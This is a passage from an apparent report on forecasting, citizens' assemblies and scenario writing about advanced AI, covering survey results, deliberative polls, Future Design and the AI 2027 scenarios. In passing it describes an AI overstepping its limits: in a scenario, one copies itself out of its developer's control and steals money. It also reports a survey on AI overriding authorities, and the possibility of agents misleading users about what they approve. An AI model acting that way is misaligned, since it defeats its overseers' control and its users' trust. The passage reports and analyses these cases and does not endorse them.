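| Same question, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI will do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters moved furthest, and the gap between them and the experts narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. The two groups converged more over nine months of news than they had during four months of organised argument in 2022, although the 2022 participants were different people and a question about impact is less divisive than one about extinction. The public hardly moved, and its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, which suggests that people may not simply pick up the evidence as it appears.

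Even the groups that changed their forecasts may have changed them too little. When the survey began, the best AI systems could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and all three groups expected this to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Even if the doubling time were as long as eight months, AI systems would reach eight hours about eleven months later, in spring 2027. The experts forecast 2030 and the public forecast 2037.

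Calibration on AI also requires careful reading of the questions. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how the institute had presented one result, and the institute corrected it. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe progress by 2030. An answer of 23% for "rapid progress" therefore meant that about 23% of panellists would choose that description, not that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought that a quarter of colleagues would exaggerate, could have given nearly the same answer. Aigazine reported the figure as the probability of rapid progress. A class could learn a lot from finding this mistake in less than an hour.

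### From next month to the next century

Even if all the Good Judgment Project's results are correct, they may not be relevant to advanced AI risk. The project asked about events that would be settled within months, while most people who worry about AI worry about something that has never happened and may be decades away.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that have since been resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Their forecasting records therefore give the public little reason to prefer either the higher or the lower risk estimates for 2100.

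The Brier score also works poorly for rare events. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, a forecaster who said 20% will score 0.08 and one who said 0.12% will score almost zero, and both are excellent scores. Researchers would need something like 100 independent cases to tell a true risk of 3% from one of 0.38%, but there is only one history of AI to observe. The chance that none of 100 cases goes wrong is about 5% if the risk is 3%, and 68% if it is 0.38%.

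One question in the 2011 tournament shows, on a small scale, why a single outcome is weak evidence of how well people reasoned. The question was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as quiet months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better. The trained teams had probably reasoned better and been unlucky, but only a long series of such questions could show that.

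Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a related doubt about people who forecast AI's technical progress well. Nardo finds that in a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, the claims about technology mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. As governments and economies start to shape what happens with AI, those forecasters will have to make predictions about subjects where their record is worse. Superforecasters have a strong record on politics but a weak one on AI. Forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects less well than the idea of a general "good forecaster" suggests.

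Supporters can reply that a distant question usually contains nearer ones that people can score. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2035 should expect certain revenues, test scores and accidents by 2027. For example, Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" described, which is a better record than most cautious forecasts have. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

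The reply is stronger for some parts of the argument than others. Indicators can show how fast AI is improving, and they have already discredited many forecasts of its pace. They provide less evidence about whether people would keep control of a very capable system, which is what the worried and sceptical groups disagreed about most. A citizen who follows the indicators should become more confident that powerful AI is coming soon, but may reasonably remain unsure how dangerous it will be.

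### When machines forecast as well as people

Training may matter less if people can ask an AI instead. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandons the view, held a year earlier, that AI forecasters were not close to the best humans. In the tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck.

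An hour's lesson improves a volunteer's forecasting scores by about a tenth. A bot that matches professional forecasters would improve them far more, with no effort from the volunteer. But citizens need help with harder questions, and Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how well AI answers conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Decisions about AI often involve conditional questions, such as how the risk of losing control would change if governments slowed the training of new models for a year. Nobody can score the answer directly, because nobody can observe both the year with the slowdown and the year without it.

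People would also need a reason to trust an AI company's model about whether AI companies are dangerous. Someone who has made fifty forecasts and seen their scores can at least ask for the model's record on similar questions, and will know how to interpret an answer of 3%.

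## Studies of citizens deliberating about AI and the long term

Citizens in democracies decide about AI collectively, but most will never take a forecasting lesson. Citizens' panels, called citizens' assemblies when they are large, give a few people time to study AI on behalf of the rest. Organisers rarely call this foresight training, but members may spend several days debating where a technology should lead, which is more practice than most workshops offer.

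### How a panel works

Most panels go through similar steps:

1. A public body or charity sets the question and, ideally, says beforehand how it will respond to the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses. From the people who reply, they draw members by lot so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
3. They write a briefing, often with an advisory group whose members disagree with each other.
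4. Members question experts, campaigners and people whom the issue affects.
5. They talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the confident members from taking over.
6. They draft recommendations and vote on them, usually requiring a large majority.

Usually only a few people in a hundred reply to an invitation to join a citizens' panel, and the draw from these volunteers corrects only for traits that organisers ask about. If half the population worries about AI and worried people are twice as likely to reply, two thirds of the volunteers will be worried. About two thirds of the panel will be too, unless the organisers also balance it for worry.

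James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, devised a variant called the deliberative poll. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then retake the survey. They do not have to agree on anything. In the fullest version, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating. If support for licensing AI developers rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% among the controls, the researchers attribute ten points of the participants' increase to the event and the other five to the news or to answering twice.

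Comparing participants with the control group cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds, because participants all read the briefing, heard the experts and talked to strangers. A third group that only read the briefing would help. If its members changed their views as much as the deliberators did, whoever wrote the briefing had most of the influence.

Some deliberative polls also test participants' factual knowledge before and after deliberation. This is better evidence of learning than an exit survey, but knowledge is not one of the four reasoning skills. Someone can learn how companies train a chatbot and still be overconfident about what chatbots will do in 2035. In 2019 Fishkin's team brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. This does not show that they reasoned better,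 just as becoming more moderate does not show that forecasters reasoned better.

### Eleven people at the safety summit

In the autumn of 2023, Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for people to have a say over data and AI, ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the British government's international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The panel's eleven members, chosen to reflect the mix of the population, went to talks at the AI Fringe, a program of public events around the summit. They also questioned experts and deliberated among themselves. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved, and help for people whose work changes because of AI.

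Those requests are reasonable, and members could make them without deciding whether AI will stall or reach superintelligence by 2030. The panel is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary people would reason about advanced AI risk, even though the summit next door was largely about that risk.

The panel's reliance on the Fringe also meant that other people had chosen many of the speakers for other audiences. The eleven members might have asked for a pause if they had spent those days with researchers on loss of control, or for faster adoption if they had spent them with doctors who use AI to read scans. A second panel with different speakers would have shown how much the choice of speakers mattered. Asking members what they learned has the same limits here as it did in the futures literacy laboratories.

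A panel of eleven can also miss common opinions. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that nobody on a randomly drawn panel of eleven holds it. With forty members, the chance drops to 1.5%.

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how forty randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, deliberated over three weekends about how their local government should use AI. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as ways AI could make county services more efficient. Together they put in more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations and rejected or dropped roughly a third, which suggests that they did not approve proposals automatically.

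Residents could also judge the county's question from experience, because most people have waited in a queue for a permit. They could not judge questions about transformative AI this way, since nobody has lived through its arrival.

Some events with similar names do not choose participants by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a stakeholder assembly held in Edinburgh on 26 March 2026, where 99 representatives of Scottish and British public life discussed AI infrastructure, adoption and governance. According to the University of Edinburgh (2026), participants kept asking "on whose terms, under whose oversight, and to whose benefit" AI should be developed, rather than whether to develop it. People who already hold public positions were perhaps unlikely to question whether to develop it. The assembly's report recommends a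 citizens' assembly, which would draw on people without such positions.

### What companies and governments have asked

The Stanford lab's newest large forum on AI took place in November 2025 and dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford University's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part on an AI-assisted online platform. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

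Participants liked AI agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. During deliberation, they became open to the riskier uses if agents protected privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's culture over ones that infer it from location or language.

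The conditions are a good sign, because "yes, if it asks me first" takes more thought than yes or no. They also suit the partners, who can add an approval button without changing their plans. Participants chose between versions of a product and did not discuss whether it should exist. A participant who trusts the approval button may be assuming that the agent will accurately show her what she is approving. That assumption fails in the cases that worry people about advanced AI, where a system misleads its user. A session on this assumption would have been a useful test of the fourth reasoning skill.

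*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the same lab, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, ran a month earlier. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI act, which deals with algorithms that help decide such things as who gets a job, a home or medical care. The act is not about generative AI, which produces text and images.

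The national groups were large enough to detect only big shifts. In a simple comparison of the two groups' final answers, the poll would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points nationally or about 26 points in Colorado. Because the same people answered twice, researchers can detect somewhat smaller differences by comparing changes in their answers, but the Colorado groups were too small to distinguish a five-point shift from noise.

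An earlier forum for Meta had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 people in a control group. Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* points out that each country recruited and deliberated separately, so the forum amounts to five independent deliberations. A shift that appeared in all five countries would be much harder to attribute to one persuasive expert or one unusual group, though a shared briefing could still have influenced it.

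Meta's first forum on generative AI was larger, with 1,545 participants, according to Stanford University's *Science and Technology*. Its questions concerned how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) examines gains in knowledge as well as attitudes, and compares participants with a control group. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* finds that participants across Meta's forums tended to accept many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly inform people. In a controlled poll by Stanford's researchers, support for AI in public services rose after people had learned about it.

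When support rises after learning, it may be because people had feared something they did not understand, or because the materials described the benefits more vividly than the dangers. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving half of the participants a briefing from supporters and the other half one from critics. If support rose in both halves, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

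The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 people help draft a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles for it to follow. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's, which is a good way to find out what many people agree on, but they did not discuss them face to face. The project also runs regular surveys in many countries, called Global Dialogues. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round, developed with the Stanford forum, about how far people trust AI agents.

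Some Global Dialogues questions were closer to the subject of transformative AI than any question in the Stanford forums. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of respondents agreed that an AI system should go against authorities or established rules when it calculates that the result would be better, and 58% thought that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected local politicians.

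Taken literally, the first statement describes a system that nobody can overrule, though respondents may have pictured a satnav ignoring a badly placed road sign. The wording also assumes that the system's calculation is right, so a panel could usefully discuss who checks it, what counts as "better", and what happens when the calculation is wrong.

None of these forums asked about transformative AI. The Stanford lab's projects listed in *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern chatbots, agents and, in Taiwan, the use of AI against misinformation. Participedia reports that Taiwan's digital ministry wanted "alignment assemblies" to explore what professionals and the public hope for and fear from generative AI. This question is also about present technology.

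The subject of a public deliberation depends on who pays for it. A company wants to know how its agent should behave next year, and a legislature wants to know what people think of its bill. The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who commissioned such projects, for what purpose and with what result. By those criteria, the forums seem to have done what their sponsors needed, and sponsors who sell AI had little reason to ask whether anyone should slow it down.

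The polls recorded opinions and in some cases facts. The forums did not score participants' probabilities or how well they updated on new evidence, but organisers could do so with small changes. In both surveys they could ask, "How likely is it that by 2030 AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company?" Halfway through, they could show everyone the same new piece of evidence and ask again. The answers would show whether people who had deliberated changed their estimates by a sensible amount, and whether their estimates shifted together because one confident expert had answered their question.

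### An expert foresight exercise that feeds an assembly

The Odyssean Institute, a British organisation that works on catastrophic risks, developed a method in 2023 that combines foresight with public deliberation, which it calls the Odyssean Process. According to its announcement of the first full run, experts on AI risk held foresight exercises in February 2026, and a national citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom was due to finish in November. The institute appears to have published no results from the assembly by early December 2026, and it plans a documentary for early 2027.

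The process has three main parts. Experts first scan the horizon, collecting possible developments and discussing which ones matter. Citizens then deliberate on what the experts found. Finally, both groups use decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods for finding a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures instead of the best policy for the most likely one. *The Odyssean Process* gives the example of redesigning a metro line. A hundred citizens would see evidence from successful redesigns elsewhere, identify their values, possible solutions and uncertainties, and then work with the experts on plans that meet several goals at once.

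One common tool in this family is regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. Suppose an assembly on AI scores three policies from 0 to 10 in each of three futures, with scores invented here for illustration.

| Policy | AI stalls | AI does most office work, under control | People nearly lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| License large training runs now | 4 | 6 | 8 |
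| Leave the rules as they are | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Pass a licensing law that takes effect if tests reveal a danger | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Licensing now has its largest regret, 5 points, if AI stalls, because it scores 4 and the best policy scores 9. Leaving the rules alone has a regret of 7 if people nearly lose control. The conditional law is never more than two points behind the best policy, so an assembly that wanted to avoid serious regret would choose it. Its members would not need to agree on how likely each future is, which is an advantage because well-informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold.

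But the result depends on which futures the experts list, so they have great influence over the answer even if the members' values are entirely their own. If the experts leave out the third future, the best policy is to leave the rules as they are, with no regret. If they add three more ways to lose control, the result doesn't change, because this method looks only at the worst case, but members may come away feeling that disaster is the normal outcome.

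When the institute described its plans, a reader raised a version of this worry, arguing that if the experts' part of the process could be captured, that single point of failure could easily neutralise the democratic part. The Odyssean Institute (2023), in *The Odyssean Process*, replied that it preferred to let the public deliberate alone first, so that the experts' horizon scan would not prime them, and to introduce the findings afterwards.

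This is a good answer, and it also lets researchers measure what members learn. Members could write down the futures they can think of before they see the scan and again a few weeks after the assembly, and researchers could count how many differ in kind and how many came straight from the experts. A member whose second list contains only the experts' futures has mostly learned their stories, while one who adds a future that neither she nor the experts had thought of, or who can explain why one of theirs is unlikely, has learned to do more than repeat them.

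Organisers describe the process partly as "socialising" findings with the public, a word that suits spreading conclusions better than testing them. The most informative results will include whether citizens could reject the experts' framing and whether any did.

### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

The most ambitious proposal is to let a citizens' assembly help decide how fast companies develop the most capable AI. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, have argued for something like it for years. They set out an early form with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way…* (*Fortune*, 2023). In August 2026 Landemore wrote in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that, given a few years, the right course would be in-person deliberation in as many countries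 as possible, ending in a global assembly, but that there may not be that much time.

A month later, Landemore and Tang gave their argument a new basis in game theory. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) begins with statements by the heads of several leading AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang argue that neither company can simply slow down, because each fears that a rival will not, and that the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

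Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Each would rather share the stag, and leaves to chase a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

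Suppose a lab values a shared slowdown at 6 and racing at 4, and gets nothing if it slows down while its rival races. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the rival will too, because at exactly two in three, slowing down is worth 6 × ⅔ = 4, the same as racing. A lab that puts the chance at 50% will race, although it would prefer a shared slowdown. If someone can show it that the rival is probably keeping its promise, it will slow down without any threat of punishment. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness they all believe.

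Whether this works depends on what a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back. If that lead is worth 10, the lab would race even if it were certain that its rival was slowing down, and evidence of the rival's slowdown would make cheating more attractive. Landemore and Tang answer that the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose ruin is worth 0 and the shared slowdown is worth 6. The lead is then worth less than the slowdown only if the chance of ruin is above 40%. A lab whose leaders put it at 3%, the median expert's estimate of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament, would still value the lead at 9.7. The case for a stag hunt is much easier to make if the lead is worth only slightly more than the slowdown, or if the rival would notice the cheating and soon start racing again. The labs' estimates of the risk therefore matter a good deal, and an assembly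 could not make the game a stag hunt merely by watching it.

The assembly would serve as a witness that might reassure rival labs and governments, because it would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of labs and governments. Its members would own no lab shares and would not be running for office. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge against risk thresholds the labs define, cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

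Assembly members also could not inspect an AI model themselves. They could decide whether the thresholds were sensible and whether the inspection was fair, but they would have to take an evaluator's word that a lab was not cheating. Even evaluators depend on what labs let them publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence in its assessment. An assembly that saw only the public version would be vouching for the assessment without having seen that evidence.

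A post by Xiyue on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), proposes a more modest role for citizens' assemblies. It considers them suited to tasks such as setting out the values that should guide policy, reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, and agreeing in advance on the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate. All three tasks rely on members' judgment about what is acceptable, a question on which experts have no special authority.

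The advance limits would also help with timing. An assembly may take a year from the first invitation to the final vote, and at AI's current pace, recommendations about particular models would be out of date by then. A rule such as "no company may train a system that its own evaluators cannot shut down" would stay relevant for longer.

#### Who writes the briefing

Because so little of the science on AI is agreed, the most serious objection to citizen deliberation about it is that organisers control the briefing. An organiser who invites four speakers who are worried about AI and one who is sceptical of the danger has largely chosen the recommendation, even with the best intentions.

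Balanced panels of speakers help, but someone must decide what counts as balance. Inviting one speaker from each side suggests that experts are evenly split, which may be false. Choosing speakers in proportion to expert opinion would leave minority views almost unheard, and nobody knows the proportions well. A better safeguard is for each side to write its own briefing and check the other's, and for organisers to tell members how they chose the speakers. Organisers could also randomly split the assembly in half, have the halves hear the sides in opposite orders, and compare their views at midday.

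People who run assemblies also have their own interests. The Odyssean Institute supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel, is the campaign's interim secretariat. Their enthusiasm may come from having seen deliberation work, but outsiders should still evaluate the assemblies the campaign hopes for.

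#### Who is in the room

An assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about 170 members from China, a similar number from India and about 40 from the United States. American politicians might not accept testimony from an assembly that is 96% foreign. Allocating seats by the size of each country's AI industry would please the American and Chinese governments but exclude most of the people the assembly is supposed to represent. Some members would also come from countries where contradicting the government in public is dangerous.

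A citizens' panel within a single country leaves out everyone who isn't on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools for summarising discussions could let tens of thousands of people deliberate in small groups, compared with tens or hundreds in earlier panels, but notes that institutions lack the capacity to govern such tools. When the subject is AI, an AI company's model would also be summarising what the public thinks of AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 47% of its respondents feel more certain about their beliefs after talking to chatbots, which is the opposite of what a facilitator hopes for.

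Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several ways to spread deliberation without relying on AI, including local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed a global report, and a body that pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate could consider the energy that AI uses. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a global assembly would teach millions of people beyond its own members about AI. The organisers were setting up the assembly to address climate first.

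*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on assemblies, where people drawn by lot deliberate, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape how large numbers of people behave. Parties, unions, churches and online communities continue after an assembly ends. This is a fair warning for foresight training. Teaching forty people in Snohomish County to reason well about AI will have little effect on the next county election if nobody else learns to do the same.

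#### Who must act on the result

A citizens' assembly's recommendations matter most when someone has promised to do something specific with them. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and two thirds of voters voted to end it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

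No parliament could make the same promise about the pace of frontier AI, because the companies are in different countries and a government that complied alone would worry about the others. The assembly is supposed to solve this problem, so its influence would at first rest on its reputation. Landemore and Tang can reply that a witness needs to be believed, not obeyed. That is right for a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to slow down if it trusts the others to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so it can believe the witness completely and keep racing.

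### Speaking for people who are not yet born

Future Design, a research program that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo began in Japan, addresses a different problem with deliberation, which is that the people most affected by long-term decisions cannot attend. Saijo asks some members of a group to speak as if they belonged to a future generation. Researchers have arguably tested this method in group experiments more than any other foresight method, usually with a game.

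Players form groups of three, each representing one generation, and the groups choose in turn. The first can take option A, worth 36 dollars, or option B, worth 27. If it takes A, both options are worth 9 dollars less to every later group. If it takes B, the next group faces the same choice. Five generations that all choose A receive 36, 27, 18, 9 and 0 dollars, a total of 90. Five that all choose B receive 27 each, a total of 135. Each group earns 9 dollars more by choosing A, and the later groups that lose money as a result have no say in the decision.

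In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo compared ordinary groups with groups in which one of the three members was assigned to represent future generations. They report that 28% of the ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of the groups with a representative. The players split real money, so choosing the sustainable option left them with less.

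The effect is large, but it provides little evidence about reasoning under uncertainty. Players knew exactly how much A would cost the next group, so they had nothing to forecast, no evidence to update on and no hidden assumption to find. The experiment measured whose interests a group takes into account, which none of the four reasoning skills covers. It was also obvious how the stand-in was meant to act, since the game has only one way to help future groups, so part of the effect may come from participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. However, an assembly that gave members the same role would create the same pressure, so this matters more for explaining what an assembly would do than for predicting it.

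Having one stand-in per group did much less to change the choice when Shibly Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Saijo took the game to Dhaka, Bangladesh. They had more success with a procedure named Future Ahead and Back. All three members first imagine that they belong to the next generation and say what they would ask of the present one. Then they return to their own generation and decide. This may work better because nobody has to argue alone against two others, and because people find it hard to ignore a request they have just made themselves.

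Yahaba, a town in northern Japan with fewer than 30,000 residents, used the device for real planning. In workshops on the town's future in 2060, some groups of residents spoke as themselves and others as people living in that year. Keishiro Hara and colleagues found that the present-day groups tended to start from current needs and shortages, while the future groups were more willing to take on difficult projects that would take a long time and built more on the town's lasting strengths, such as its landscape. The two kinds of group then negotiated in pairs, and more than half of the priorities they agreed on came from the future groups. According to Saijo, residents who spoke as future people in discussions of the water supply also accepted higher charges so that the town could replace ageing pipes.

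The Yahaba case included only a handful of groups, and the same researchers promoted the method and studied it. The residents also knew that the town wanted to think about the long term. But they had to negotiate with people who disagreed, and the town was going to use the outcome, so the case eases some of the doubts about laboratory studies of students playing for 9 dollars. It fits the laboratory result well enough to make the method worth trying elsewhere.

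Speaking for future people would be harder in an assembly on AI. A resident who represents the Yahaba of 2060 can be sure that its people will want working pipes, but a member of an AI assembly has no similarly certain need to argue from. She could blame today's generation for delaying cures that would have saved her parents, or for racing to build machines that now run her country. Being asked to represent the future does not help her choose between these arguments, so she will probably rely on a film, that morning's expert or her own opinion, and her role will give the argument extra moral weight.

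Organisers could send two visitors from the future instead of one. The first would come from a world where people slowed AI down and regretted it, and the second from a world where people regretted not slowing it down. The other members would ask each visitor what had gone wrong and when someone could have noticed. They would then estimate how likely each world is, leaving some probability for worlds neither visitor described. Members would then be practising three of the four skills, instead of only being asked for sympathy. A comparison group with a single visitor would show whether the second one made a difference.

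Even then, the device cannot represent a future in which AI has caused human extinction, because every visitor an organiser invents must come from a 2060 in which people survived.

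## Which AI futures people and scenario authors produce

A panel member who has to speak for the people of 2060 will probably start from a story she already knows. Foresight training may leave most people with the story they started with, or only replace a film's story with the organiser's. Researchers can examine this by comparing the futures people write with what they had read or watched beforehand.

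### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality is the hope that AI will help people live much longer. The matching fear, inhumanity, is that they will lose their identity in the process.
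- Ease is a life free of work, and obsolescence is what it becomes when nobody needs you.
- Gratification means that AI fulfils people's desires. Alienation means that people then have no use for one another.
- Dominance is the hope of using AI to gain power over others, and uprising is the fear that it will turn against us.

Each hope about AI has a matching fear, and the difference between them is how much control people have. For example, a machine that does all the work could be a relief or a threat, depending on whether people can still decide how they live.

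Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan later surveyed a representative sample of British people about the eight stories. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, excited more people than they worried. Respondents also tended to feel they had no influence over how AI develops.

The catalogue covers advanced AI risk unevenly. Uprising is close to loss of human control, but concentration of power appears mainly as a hope, because the story is told from the point of view of the person who gains the power. Someone who knows only these eight stories may never have pictured a future in which AI does exactly what its owner wants and the harm comes from what the owner wants.

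### Used futures

In *Six Pillars* (2008), Sohail Inayatullah, who devised causal layered analysis, calls an image of the future "used" when someone has unconsciously borrowed it from someone else. His example is Asian cities that followed the Western pattern of rapid, unplanned growth after many Western mayors had come to regret it.

A government that wants its country to "win the AI race" may also have a used future, meaning one borrowed from others. The goal makes some sense for the United States and China, which have the leading companies. A country with no such company and few advanced chips is in a different position, and its citizens might get further by discussing what they would want from whoever wins.

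A borrowed future can still be a good one, since most good ideas are borrowed. A better test is whether participants can state the assumptions the original depended on, which is the fourth reasoning skill. A facilitator can start by asking them where they first came across their future.

### One storyline or five

Scenario texts are an obvious source for foresight training. The best-known one about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tells a single story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI to speed up AI research while racing a Chinese rival. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the more hopeful slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises.

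A storyline this detailed contains predictions that readers can check. For instance, the team predicted that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026 and that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington. The scenario also leaves out a lot, including any stall in progress. The team dismisses Congress in a footnote as too slow and too divided to stop the company, and in the chapters up to mid-2027 the public appears mainly as anxious workers and those protesters. A class of future voters would learn from the scenario that voters hardly matter, which the team assumes with little argument.

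The title of *AI 2027* also misleads people about the forecast, because a story has to pick one date and most readers will remember it. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the remaining 53% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls after 2029.

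The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, chose breadth. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios on two axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several are in front:

- In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful, narrow jobs.
- In Big AI, a few American companies come to control the tools everyone depends on.
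- In Diplomacy, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, and the scare leads governments to cooperate.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China build secret state projects.
- In Takeoff, AI research automates itself and leads to superintelligence.

Each scenario has two endings. Arms Race, for example, ends in a war over Taiwan or in a tense balance between rival blocs.

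The Centre describes building its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict dangerous models. These have 512 possible combinations of answers (2⁹). The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, and revised them after comments from experts.

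The most important step is discarding combinations, since ruling out any one pair of answers removes 128 of them, a quarter of the total. The team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it judged that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without such automation. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models lead to no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers and the team had to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is a sensible way to prepare a government for trouble, but a citizen who read all the scenarios to decide whether to allow such models would find none in which allowing them goes well.

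The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it. Readers therefore practise considering several outcomes but get no help judging how likely each one is. "AI 2027" gives readers a forecast but little practice with alternatives.

A third kind of text is a recommendation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind "AI 2027", published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team describes it as what should happen, not what will. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want a "verified slowdown" agreed between the two countries. Because the two texts look alike and come from the same people, a teacher who hands out both needs to label "AI 2027" as a probable future and *AI 2040* as a preferable one.

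### How the early dates have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the forecast of $18 billion.

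That 65% depends on how the graders weighted their results. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen measurable predictions, would not dominate. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, so a plain average of all fifteen gives 75%.

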